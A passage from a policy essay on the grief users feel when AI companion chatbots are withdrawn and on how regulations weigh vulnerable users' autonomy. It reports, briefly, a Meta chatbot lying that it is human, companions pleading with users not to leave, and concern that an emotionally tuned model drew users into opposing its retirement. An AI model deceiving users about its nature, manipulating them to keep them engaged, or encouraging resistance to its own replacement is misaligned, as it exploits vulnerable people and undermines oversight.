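The negativity lasted nearly a month, until the study's data ended on 28 February. The feature had not yet returned by then, so the study can't show how quickly people recovered or whether getting the old version back helped.

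The same team asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn their Replika (64) less than a pet (75), but more than a favourite app, car or brand. Yet they expected to be no more disappointed at losing Replika than at losing the app or car, which suggests that mourning is more than strong disappointment.

In a further experiment, 320 users of various companions imagined an update. Average mourning was 8 if nothing changed and 51 if the companion turned cold, but 39 if the user could go back to the original. Mourning could rise even when the update made the companion more capable. It averaged 40 when other participants imagined that such a companion was now in love with 600 people at once, compared with 14 if nothing changed. These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than Reddit posts, but they measure only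 the feelings people predict they would have. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes some evidence from real users, a survey taken shortly after the Replika change. Those who perceived a greater change of identity reported more mourning and worse mental health.

### Soulmate, 2023

Some unhappy Replika users moved to a smaller app called Soulmate. Later the same year, Soulmate announced that it would close in about a week, so these users faced a second loss.

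Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, asked 58 Soulmate users open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most described the loss as a death, either literally or metaphorically. One man, Mike, said that losing his companion Anne felt like "losing the love of my life", according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* The Syracuse University iSchool notes that a few users were merely disappointed.

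During the week's notice, many people planned for the end together with their companion, and most saved its persona so that they could re-create it on another app. Futurism reports that a user called Coyote asked her companion, Allur, whether she should copy it elsewhere. It told her not to, and the day before the closure she held a ritual she had devised herself. Banks's study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether notice made the loss easier. But *Disrupted Companionship* cites an experiment in which people felt less loss when researchers warned them before ending an immersive conversation with an AI, especially if they were strongly attached to it.

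### GPT-4o, 2025 and 2026

On 6 and 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. After protests it brought GPT-4o back within days as an option for paying customers. The return was temporary. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI announced in early 2026 that in February it would end access to GPT-4o through its API, the channel that other companies' software uses.

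*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X that carried the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, 13% complained that the change of model had disrupted the person's work, and 6% did both. Some of the grief was intense. Lai quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

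Only 381 accounts wrote these posts, and people who didn't mind the change had little reason to use the hashtag. More than half the posts fitted none of Lai's categories. The 27% is therefore a share of campaigners' posts over nine days, and it doesn't measure how many of ChatGPT's users were attached to the model.

Many campaigners were angry as well as sad. One wrote that choosing whom to talk to was "a basic right that you took away". Lai argues that the lack of choice turned private grievances into a campaign about rights, although the posts can only show that the two complaints went together. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set of roughly 57,000 posts by theme and found slightly more about OpenAI's conduct than about people's experiences with GPT-4o. A single score for negative feeling would not distinguish between two commenters in *The GPT-4o Shock*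 (2025), a Japanese user who had "cried all morning" and an English speaker who complained that the new version reasoned badly.

### Andrea and Xander

Researchers can learn little about what one person has lost by counting posts. In *Tinged with Heartbreak*, Hollis (2026) follows Andrea, a middle-aged autistic businesswoman who had a six-month relationship with her Replika companion, Xander. Hollis found her through Reddit in May 2025 and corresponded with her by email and direct message until October, checking repeatedly that she still consented.

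Andrea called Xander her first real friendship "in decades". They communicated in writing, which suited her, and Xander kept her company through autistic burnout and sensory meltdowns. With Xander she could drop the non-autistic social scripts she followed at work. Physical contact overwhelms her senses, so she valued being able to imagine touch without feeling it. The lack of physical touch would be a drawback for the people McCarthy and colleagues interviewed who valued hugs.

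Then an update changed Xander's way of speaking, gender, memory and relationship status. A reset brought back only the name. Andrea fed in old conversations and tried prompts that other users had shared for undoing updates. She also tried ChatGPT, Gemini and the companion app Nomi. None of it restored the bond, and she said she could not "connect the same way with another AI again".

Hollis interprets this using two concepts from the study of grief. Disenfranchised grief, a term from Kenneth Doka, is grief that a person cannot openly acknowledge or mourn because others don't regard the loss as real. Andrea tried not to cry in front of her husband. Her therapist specialised in grief but acknowledged hers only now and then.

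Pauline Boss describes a loss that never becomes certain or final as ambiguous loss. Someone may be physically gone but still present in the mind, like a missing soldier, or physically present but changed beyond recognition, as in advanced dementia. Andrea's loss of Xander was closer to the second kind, because something with that name was still on her phone. She refused to delete it and kept paying for two subscriptions while trying to get the money back.

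*"Death" of a Chatbot* found a similar pattern in Reddit posts. People who thought a change was reversible got stuck trying to fix it, while people who had ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. This makes restrictions harder to rank by severity. Removing romantic features may leave a user unsure for months whether there is anything to mourn, even though it seems milder than closing the service because the user keeps the companion. However, the Replika users who held out for the old version did get it back.

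*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) goes further and describes such separations as abrupt, absolute and unannounced, with no possibility of reunion. That description fits some withdrawals much better than others. Soulmate's users had a week to say goodbye, and GPT-4o returned within days.

Hollis argues that Andrea's grief went beyond what even Doka's concept covers, because a company chose to end the relationship and left her no recourse. That may be right, but it rests on one woman's account, which Hollis had little means of verifying. The case shows what withdrawing a companion can do to a disabled user, but not how often this happens or whether Andrea would have recovered sooner if the people around her had taken the loss seriously.

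### China, July 2026

The largest known withdrawal followed new Chinese rules on humanlike AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026. Tencent had removed the persona feature from its assistant Yuanbao in June. Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026) reports that on 4 July ByteDance and Alibaba told users of their assistants, Doubao and Qwen, that they would do the same. Users would no longer be able to create custom characters or talk to the ones they had. Doubao's characters stopped working on 15 July, 11 days after the notice. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* dates the end of Qwen's humanlike characters to 10 July.

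Doubao's users had three months, until 15 October, to read their old conversations and copy them by screenshot or text export. TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) reported that Qwen's users had the same three months, but The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone* reported that they had no such period.

ByteDance also offered to move characters to its sister app, Maoxiang. According to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, the two apps' servers aren't connected, and users doubted that the transferred characters would be the ones they knew. A woman surnamed Tang, who had used her character to develop stories, tried moving to Maoxiang but gave up because the app showed advertisements and the AI kept breaking character.

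*Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days and said it was as if their parents had forced them apart. A postgraduate in Kunming told Sixth Tone that her companion, based on a video-game character, had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. At one stage she talked to it for more than five hours a day. A woman in Hebei with few friends at school said her life had gradually become boring without her companion.

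Some of the accounts would strengthen a regulator's case. An Xu, a 15-year-old in Shanghai, told The Information that she saw her companion "as family, even as a lover". Another user, surnamed Chen, modelled hers on an ex-boyfriend, uploaded recordings of his voice and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. Sixth Tone's reporter describes her use as an addiction that made her cling harder to the past. The copy was more attentive than the man had been, and she came to value it above her memories of him. When it disappeared, she joined a group campaigning for users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy elsewhere. She said she would gladly pay to have the original copy back.

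Reporters found these people partly because they were upset, though Fu also spoke to a designer who said she wasn't especially attached to AI. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June, but ByteDance hasn't published a recent count of custom characters. Nobody outside the company can tell what share of their owners grieved.

### Measuring many withdrawals at once

*Disrupted Companionship* is the best attempt at a general estimate. For 19 of its 30 events, it gathered 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the event to 14 days after it. Programs trained on communities such as Reddit's SuicideWatch labelled each one for signs of distress. The study projected the earlier trend forwards, using communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to correct for unrelated events. It then estimated θ, the jump on the day of the event, and ψ, the change in the daily trend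 afterwards. For anxiety, θ was 0.0966 on a logarithmic scale, so the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by about 10% (e^0.0966 ≈ 1.10).

| Distress expressed in posts | Rise in odds after an average disruption | Extra rise if it cut off part of the relationship | Extra rise if the company gave no practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10.1% | – | – |
| Stress | 5.8% | 12.3% | – |
| Suicidal expression | 11.5% | 45.6% | – |
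| Loneliness | – | 35.2% | 49.2% |
| Depression | – | 9.7% | 7.7% |

A dash marks an effect too uncertain to report. Several of the reported effects are also uncertain, and the 95% interval for the average rise in suicidal expression includes zero. A rise in odds can also sound larger than it is. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal feelings before the change, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the figure to about 2.2%.

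The most important factor was whether a change removed something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation, even when the app stayed open. Loneliness rose less when companies offered practical help, such as exports, refunds or continued access to an older model. But companies chose when to offer help, so the difference may have other causes.

After the initial jump, stress fell by about 0.4% a day relative to its earlier trend. At that rate, the jump would disappear after about 15 days, just outside the period the study covers. But where companies had given inadequate warning, the odds of depression rose by 1.4% a day relative to events with better notice.

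These figures describe communities, and the mix of people posting in a community changes when something goes wrong. After Replika's change, daily posts in its communities quadrupled. If upset users post more and contented users stay quiet, the share of distressed posts rises even if nobody's health has changed. The labelling programs may also mislabel posts about a companion's "death" as posts about the writer's own.

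### Who is missing

Hardly any of this evidence concerns disabled people as a group. *Disrupted Companionship* found no reliably stronger reaction when a change directly affected children or people with health conditions. But it could easily have missed a real difference, because only nine of the 30 events affected these groups directly and the study could measure only 19 events in total. One of the nine was the end of Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children. Its maker closed after a funding round collapsed, and separate research documented distress among the children who lost the robot. People with dementia or intellectual disabilities seldom post on Reddit and barely appear in any of these studies.

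Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, searched four databases and found only 14 studies on dependence and grief of this kind. Seven were purely qualitative. The evidence of anxiety, insomnia and withdrawal symptoms in them came mostly from what users wrote or said, not from standard clinical measures. No study here followed people for a year after losing a companion, so there is no good estimate of how many suffer lasting harm.

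### Grief or dependence?

Supporters of restrictions may take this distress as confirmation that users were dependent, while opponents may take it as proof that people lost something valuable. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher who saw the #keep4o campaign as a warning, because a model tuned to people's emotions had led them to oppose its retirement.

Distress after losing a companion doesn't show whether it was a valued relationship or a harmful dependence, because people would be distressed in either case, as a widow is without her husband and a smoker is without cigarettes. Treating grief as proof of dependence also repeats the mistake of the doctor who wouldn't believe that Owen was happy. Either reaction would count against the companion, since the same reasoning would treat calm as proof that it didn't matter much.

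The evidence for whether someone was dependent is how hard they found it to cut down, and how much harm their use did, before the companion was withdrawn. Hollis's account of Andrea before the update mostly describes benefits. The student in Kunming used her companion for hours a day, which may be a sign of a problem, but she also credits it with restoring her confidence. Chen's case is the most worrying because the copy seems to have held her back while it was still running. Even so, she may also have lost something she loved, since a person can be both dependent on a companion and bereaved when it is taken away.

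Users may also be angry, and they often express anger in the same posts that suggest dependence or grief. A user who wants a refund, or who resents a company for deciding for her, may be neither dependent nor grieving.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations with better data. They would need to record sleep, work, time with other people and failed attempts to cut down while the companion was still available, follow the same people for a year after it was gone, and compare them with people who kept theirs. Character.AI may have created such a comparison group by accident when it ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in late 2025, because 17-year-olds lost their companions and 18-year-olds kept them. If the companions were harmful, the younger group should on average be sleeping better and seeing more of their friends than the older group a year later, even if the first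 weeks were bad. If the younger group were lonelier, the companions had probably been helping. However, some teenagers lie about their age, and a result for teenagers might not hold for someone like Andrea.

How users respond to a replacement is harder to interpret. Someone who is content with any new chatbot probably missed the conversation more than the particular companion. Someone who rejects every substitute, as Andrea did, seems to miss a particular partner, but this could also be a sign of dependence, since smokers are loyal to brands too.

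There is a little evidence of relief and recovery. In their review, Alcívar Ponce and colleagues report that some users gradually regained self-control after a disruption, and some began to spend more time with other people. Others showed separation anxiety and grief that did not resolve. The review doesn't show how many users were in each group. The deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues adds little evidence on this question, because few of its participants had been using AI for company.

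People can also grieve while they recover. *"Death" of a Chatbot* quotes a married man who role-played as a prince with a female knight to protect him. He noticed how much time he was spending in that world and uninstalled the app for the sake of his wife and children. He called the decision hard and did not say he regretted it, but he felt empty and "broken" afterwards.

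## Which restrictions respect the autonomy of vulnerable users?

The married man who uninstalled his AI knight made that decision himself. A restriction makes it for people who may disagree, so much depends on how the rule picks them out. Some rules go by status, usually age. Others wait for signs that a user is coming to harm, and others pick out nobody, because they restrain the company instead. The same four questions apply to them all:

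- Is the rule neutral about disability? A disabled adult should have the same freedom as a non-disabled adult in the same position.
- Is it proportionate? It should not take away more than the harm justifies.
- Can the person challenge it? Someone with the power to reverse the decision has to listen.
- Is it the least restrictive rule that works? Meta's notice to Thongbue Wongbandue was mild, but it failed.

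### Children in China and New York

China's Interim Measures have applied since 15 July 2026 to AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Companies may not provide anyone under 18 with a virtual partner or family member (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). They need a parent's consent before offering a child under 14 any other service of this kind, and they must identify minors and move them to a special mode in which parents can block characters, limit spending and see a summary of the child's use.

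The Measures ban pornographic content for everyone but let adults have AI partners, so ByteDance and Alibaba seem to have gone further than required when they withdrew custom characters from all users of their assistants. Fear of fines probably doesn't explain the decision, since the maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). But regulators can also order a company to stop a service, and the companies may have decided that identifying every minor and completing the mandatory safety assessments was not worth the effort.

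New York has gone into much more detail. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on 28 October 2026 whose text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists 12 "unsafe AI companion features". Companies may not provide them to minors, or to any user whose age they have not checked. A chatbot has an unsafe feature if it:

1. suggests that it is human, alive or has human emotions;
2. claims a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
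3. offers personal opinions or emotional appeals;
4. flatters the user;
5. raises the user's emotions without being asked;
6. uses health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago;
7. deceives minors about being a machine without feelings;
8. simulates companionship, or deceives minors, in some other way that the attorney general identifies in regulations;
9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse;
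10. encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults;
11. puts engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails;
12. produces sexually explicit material.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The starting date in the text is 1 January 2027, although Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June.

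Few people would want a chatbot to encourage a 12-year-old to starve herself or keep secrets from adults. The first six features are more debatable, because several also describe ordinary conversation. The law appears to cover almost any chatbot that can discuss more than one subject. An app that tells a pupil her essay is wonderful and that it loved the ending may have flattered her, expressed an opinion and claimed an emotion. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Justine Gluck, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

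The limit on memory could be especially hard on disabled teenagers. An autistic 15-year-old who tells a chatbot on Monday that sarcasm confuses her would have to tell it again on Tuesday. If she talked about suicide on Monday, a good crisis protocol should take that into account on Tuesday, but the rule, read literally, would prevent this. Letting her choose to save such facts would be less restrictive and probably safer.

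### Why childhood is different

If New York may restrict a 17-year-old in this way, why may it not do the same to an adult with an intellectual disability who understands less? The usual answer relies on the idea of evolving capacities. Under Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, parents guide their children according to the children's growing abilities, so the guidance should shrink as the child matures.

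An age limit applies to everyone for the same years and ends automatically. Because every adult has lived under it, it doesn't mark anyone as lesser. A limit on people with Down's syndrome would apply to a minority, possibly for life, and would mark them in the way Perske condemns. Children also normally have parents with a legal duty to decide for them, while Leanne, at 34, neither has nor needs anyone in that role.

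Saying that a disabled adult has "the mind of a ten-year-old" blurs this difference. The adult has had decades of experience, while a ten-year-old with the same test score has not rented a flat, managed a budget or been through a break-up. The child will also probably understand much more in five years, whereas a restriction on the adult may never be lifted. Article 3 of the UN disability convention also applies the principle of evolving capacities to disabled children, so a disabled 16-year-old should gain freedom on the same timetable as her classmates.

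The idea also counts against a single age limit of 18. New York's law treats a six-year-old and a 17-year-old alike, although a 17-year-old there can legally consent to sex with a person. China at least distinguishes between younger and older children by requiring parental consent below 14. With a single age limit, nobody has to assess a child's maturity. That may justify a simple rule on sexual material, but it is a weak reason to stop a chatbot from telling a 17-year-old that it has a favourite book.

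Parents' powers should also weaken as children grow up. China's December 2025 draft rules would have let guardians have a minor's past conversations deleted. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, which translates the draft, describes a hypothetical 16-year-old whose only outlet for years of stress has been an AI companion, and whose parent has the entire chat history deleted by emailing the company. The final Measures omit this power.

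### What age checks cost adults

New York's law defines a covered minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, but it also requires the company to check that a user is an adult before providing the 12 features. A company therefore can't avoid the restrictions by not asking. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* criticized this as a contradiction in an earlier version of the bill. In practice, an adult who can't or won't prove their age gets the children's version. If Leanne lived in New York and failed the check, Jay could no longer call himself her boyfriend or remember how the disco went.

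The law doesn't let a company accept a user's word that they are an adult, but it has some good safeguards. The company must offer more than one method of checking, including one that works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information it collects for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires it to keep it, and may not use it for anything else.

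Disabled adults could still find the checks harder than others do. Leanne may have no driving licence, and if her mother keeps her passport, she would have to ask for it and explain why she needed it. Software that estimates age from a face avoids this problem but may underestimate the age of someone whose condition makes them look younger. The law gives adults wrongly treated as children no right of appeal, only a website where they can complain to the attorney general. China's Measures, by contrast, require companies to provide an appeals channel for users classified as minors.

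Other proposals are cruder. A Missouri bill, HB 2032, would have frozen every existing companion account on 28 August 2026 until the user proved their age, according to a summary from the Missouri House of Representatives. A month's grace period would have let adults verify their age without losing access to their companions, and would have protected children nearly as well. A federal bill, S. 3062, would require age verification by government identification or another reliable method and would ban minors from using AI companions, according to the text reproduced by Bill Sponsor.

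An age check that stores no data is a modest burden to place on adults to keep children away from erotic role-play, and most adults already accept something similar when they buy alcohol. It is harder to justify requiring the check just because a chatbot remembers what the user said yesterday.

### Older people

China's draft was considerably stricter about older people than the final text. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the Measures (2026) lets readers compare the two article by article.

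| | Draft, December 2025 | Final Measures, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency contact or guardian at registration | Required for minors and older users | Required for all users |
| Companions that imitate an older user's relatives | Banned | Not banned |
| Other duties towards older users | Help them set up an emergency contact and notify that person of danger | Give guidance on healthy use, display risk warnings and answer requests for help promptly |
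| A user clearly at risk of suicide | A human operator takes over and the company calls the contact | The company intervenes and calls the contact |

The draft's ban on simulated relatives would have stopped a widow of 70, but not a widow of 50, from talking to a companion modelled on her late husband. Its supporters could cite fraud, since a fake grandson might ask for money, and confusion, since someone with dementia might believe that her husband was alive. Both dangers are real, but neither is limited to older people. A rule that no companion may claim to be a living relative, or ask for money while posing as one, would address most of the danger at any age and still let the widow talk to her companion.

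The final duties towards older users leave the choice with them, so the duties are easy to justify as proportionate. They are still slightly insulting to those who don't need the guidance, such as a retired software engineer, and they don't cover a 50-year-old with early dementia. Offering everyone the same guidance would solve both problems. The Measures also encourage companies to develop AI companionship for older people, which suggests that the drafters saw older people as customers as well as people at risk of harm.

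Asking everybody for an emergency contact is more neutral than asking only older people. But the loneliest users may have nobody to name, and the Measures do not specify whether they can register without a contact.

### Adults with a diagnosis

Trackers of American legislation, such as Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, list bans on minors' access as a separate category. A brief search found no US bill that would restrict vulnerable adults as a class, although one may exist. The closest proposal is from Dong and Wang (2026), legal scholars at Xiamen University, in *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services*. They criticise the Chinese Measures for sorting users only by age and want to extend special protection to people with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems.

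Under their proposal, these users would name a contact, who would have to consent before the company offered the user emotional companionship. Before anyone opened a high-risk feature such as a custom AI partner, the company would also use questionnaires and the person's behaviour to assess their understanding and mental state. Users could choose to submit medical evidence. The company would reassess users whose behaviour changed markedly, and people at high risk with no guardian or other support could lose the most immersive features.

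Requiring the company to obtain the contact's consent creates a barrier to access, although Dong and Wang insist that the contact would only aid decisions. If the contact were her mother, Leanne would lose Jay. The proposal takes away part of a person's decision because of their status, which the UN committee rejects, and it would do so even if Leanne fully understood Jay. When a professional's assessment and the company's test disagree, Dong and Wang favour the more cautious reading, so a favourable report from Leanne's psychologist might not help her. Many people would hide their diagnosis, especially from a company that profits from their attachment.

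The proposal is much better at letting users contest a result. They could submit newer medical evidence and have a person review the decision within a reasonable time. Dong and Wang would also bar companies from using the results for pricing or marketing.

They borrow the idea of a prior assessment from finance, where firms must check that an investment suits the customer. But investment firms give their questionnaire to customers whether or not they have a diagnosis, so the comparison supports a more neutral rule. A companion app could likewise give every new user the facts that Priya and Tom explained to Leanne, ask a few questions and explain again whatever the user got wrong, without labelling anyone or requiring a contact's permission.

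### Reminders, helplines and phone calls

A rule triggered by signs of harm seems fairer, because it restricts no one until those signs appear. China's Measures set out several levels of response. Every user gets a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the company must display a prominent message saying that they are talking to an AI. If the user's emotions become extreme, the chatbot must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. The company is required to call the guardian or emergency contact only if there is a clear danger to life or health, or a major financial loss.

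In Xinhua's report on the day the rules took effect (2026), Zhang Jiyu of Renmin University defends this kind of graduated response, with supportive messages for general risks and alerts to designated contacts for serious ones. This is more proportionate than calling a user's family just because the user is attached to a chatbot. Its weak point is the reminder that the chatbot isn't human. Liu Xiaochun, another expert in the report, suggests telling confused users, "This is a machine, not a real person." That would help someone like Wongbandue if he could take it in, but Leanne already knows it, and there is little evidence that a pop-up reduces dependence.

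American laws mostly require companies to respond to a crisis by giving the user information. California's SB 243 requires companies to have a protocol for suicidal messages from any user, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026). New York's 2025 AI companion law imposes a similar duty, which the State Senate presented as a response to risks facing "vulnerable people of all ages". Giving users a helpline number lets them decide whether to call and does not disclose the conversation to anyone else.

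Even this requires software to read every user's messages, including the intimate messages of people who are well. The Chinese draft called for companies to assess every user's emotions and degree of dependence, while promising to protect privacy. Under the final text, companies no longer have that explicit duty but are still expected to notice dependence. A company that knows which users are most attached also knows which would pay the most to keep their companion. A law that requires detection should therefore forbid companies from using the results for any other purpose. A suggestion to take a break can be based on hours of use alone, without reading any messages.

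False alarms matter more as the response becomes more intrusive. In the earlier example where 0.15% of users were in trouble, the detector flagged 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake. Calling a contact for everyone flagged does more good than harm overall only if the good done by a correct call is more than about 7.4 times (9,985 / 1,350) the harm done by a mistaken one. Preventing a suicide easily meets that condition, but telling a woman's brother that she spends her evenings with an AI boyfriend does not.

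A mistaken call to an emergency contact can do serious damage. It may reveal a man's sexuality to his family, or give an abusive carer a reason to search his phone. China's inclusion of major financial loss as a trigger is risky too, since the emergency contact is sometimes the person taking the money. Adult users should choose the contact, be able to change it at any time and see the message in advance. "She may be in danger and needs someone to check on her" is enough, with no mention of the companion or anything she told it.

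Human intervention can also go wrong. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, report the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. The final Measures no longer require a human to take over. According to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*, California's proposed AB 1988, then in a Senate committee, would make a companion stop replying after repeated expressions of crisis until a human moderator had reviewed the case. Late at night, that could take away the only thing a suicidal person is talking to. The pause is defensible only if a moderator arrives within minutes or the app connects the user to a crisis line before it stops replying.

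Xin Yanyan, interviewed in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), says China will have to keep addressing in practice how to balance users' autonomy with necessary protection. A sensible rule for adults is to offer the user help on modest evidence of trouble, but to tell someone else only if the danger is serious and immediate or the user agreed to it beforehand.

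### What the company may not do

A conduct rule can protect vulnerable users without identifying them. One of the best examples is in China's Measures, which require a company to end the session promptly when a user asks to leave and forbid it to keep them there by continuing the conversation. This rules out the hints and pleas that De Freitas and colleagues found in replies to users who said goodbye. The rule applies to every user and takes away nothing that Owen values in Mara. The Measures also forbid companies to make replacing human contact or inducing dependence a goal of the service, although a regulator would find it much harder to check a company's goals than its replies.

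Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or particular social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also has the aim or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to Dong and Wang, Vietnam's AI law similarly forbids exploiting the weaknesses of groups that include children, older people and disabled people.

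Naming disability is much less objectionable here than in an access rule. Owen doesn't have to prove anything before he talks to Mara, and his multiple sclerosis becomes relevant only if the company has taken advantage of it. Companies might still turn disabled customers away to avoid liability, so regulators should make clear that serving them does not in itself count as exploitation.

The rule may cover fewer cases than its supporters hope. Geopolitechs writes that a companion designed to hook its users would clearly be illegal in the EU, but the Act also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. Losing an hour of sleep might not count as significant harm. The widowed accountant might not be protected either, since grief is not obviously the kind of "social situation" the Act covers. Another provision, Article 5(1)(a), covers purposefully manipulative techniques used on anyone,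 but it also requires significant harm.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. It too expressed concern for vulnerable people, namely minors and the emotionally fragile, but its legal objections concerned transparency, the absence of age checks and Luka's reliance on contracts that children cannot validly make. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for similar failings. The authority did not tell Luka in either decision how to recognise an emotionally fragile adult or what to do for one, and Luka's removal of erotic role-play for everyone distressed many of the people the order was meant to protect. A regulator worried about fragile adults should say what conduct it wants changed and ask the company how existing users will cope with the change.

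American campaigners have proposed the People-First Chatbot Bill, which covers all chatbots and all users rather than particular categories. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), it would limit the use of chat logs for purposes such as targeted advertising, and restrict the use of personal data so that chatbots are less able to employ manipulative companion-like features. Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026) argues that chatbot makers should be held responsible in the same way as makers of faulty airbags and chargers that start fires.

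The bill treats disabled users the same as everyone else, but it could still do harm. A companion uses personal data to remember that Owen was in pain last night. If the final wording prevented that, it would spoil the relationship for all users, disabled or not. Limits on advertising and on pressuring users to stay would avoid this problem, as would a rule that lets users decide what a companion remembers.

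### Twelve state laws, and what came after

By September 2026, 12 US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

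All 12 laws require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to respond to signs of suicide or self-harm. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a stronger response when the signs are severe or recurring, and Oregon's law calls for clinical best practice to guide that response. All but New York's and Rhode Island's laws add protections for minors, such as blocks on sexual content, limits on manipulative rewards and tools for parents. Colorado and Georgia require companies to estimate users' ages, though Georgia requires this only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content. Connecticut's law is the strictest for minors, barring companies from offering them a companion that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions.

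The most useful provision for adults is Washington's, which requires companies to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Several other states forbid this only with minors. A rule like this would have forbidden the lie that Meta's chatbot told Wongbandue, without anyone having to assess him or take his phone. It might inconvenience people who enjoy role-play with a supposedly human character, but an exception for clearly labelled fiction could deal with that.

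Two states have gone further since the survey. Levy reports that California's governor signed a law in September requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. New York's list of 12 features followed in October. That month, eight states sued OpenAI under their existing consumer protection laws, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults. Such laws protect adults from deception without classifying some of them as vulnerable.

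### How firm should the limits be?

*Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker from the American consumer group Public Citizen, grades state bills by how far they protect minors. It places California's SB 243 among the bills that cover only "extreme harms" rather than those that also address manipulative features. Public Citizen also offers legislators a model bill.

The case for firm limits is that milder measures rely on the people least able to use them. Users have to read the notice, set the time limit and write the complaint, and they are often lonely, exhausted or 13 years old. Individual assessments are slow and humiliating, as W found after eight of them. A firm rule on the product spares users all this, just as drivers don't have to negotiate with manufacturers for working airbags. Waiting for better evidence is also risky when children are growing up with the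 product. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. They may not act on that preference, but a government could reasonably decide not to wait for better evidence.

Opponents reply that legislators see the harms and not the benefits. ITIF, a Washington think tank, complains in *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) that many state bills address only the risks, although children are not the only users or the only ones who can benefit. A suicide leads to a lawsuit and a hearing, but no statistics record the man who gets through a bad winter with a companion's help. Firm rules also affect more people than legislators intend, because a company facing vague duties will often find it cheapest to withdraw the product from everybody. The adults who then lose their companions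 had no say in the rule and usually cannot appeal against it.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different restrictions. The comparison with airbags supports strict rules about how a companion behaves. It doesn't support restricting who may have one, because airbags make cars safer without barring disabled people from driving. The argument about lost benefits is a strong objection to bans on adults, but a weak objection to a rule that a companion must let its user end a conversation. Legislators can therefore regulate conduct strictly while being reluctant to restrict adults' access. They should also write the conduct rules precisely enough that companies have no excuse to close the service. "Do not obstruct a user who asks to leave" meets that standard, but "do not simulate companionship" would not if it applied to adults, because it would prohibit the product itself.

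## How should the two harms be weighed?

Some rules, however precisely written, will take companions away from people who already have them. Anyone deciding on such a rule has to weigh the harm of continued dependence against the harm of losing a companion.

### What to compare

Owen often goes to bed late because Mara keeps him talking. A regulator considering closing the app would have to estimate how many users would suffer from dependence or from grief, how badly, and for how long. These estimates will be rough, and dependence may not last. About a quarter of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues reached a second time had stopped using chatbots altogether. Dependent users may have been the least likely to stop, but a regulator who assumed that nobody stops would overestimate the benefit of closing the app.

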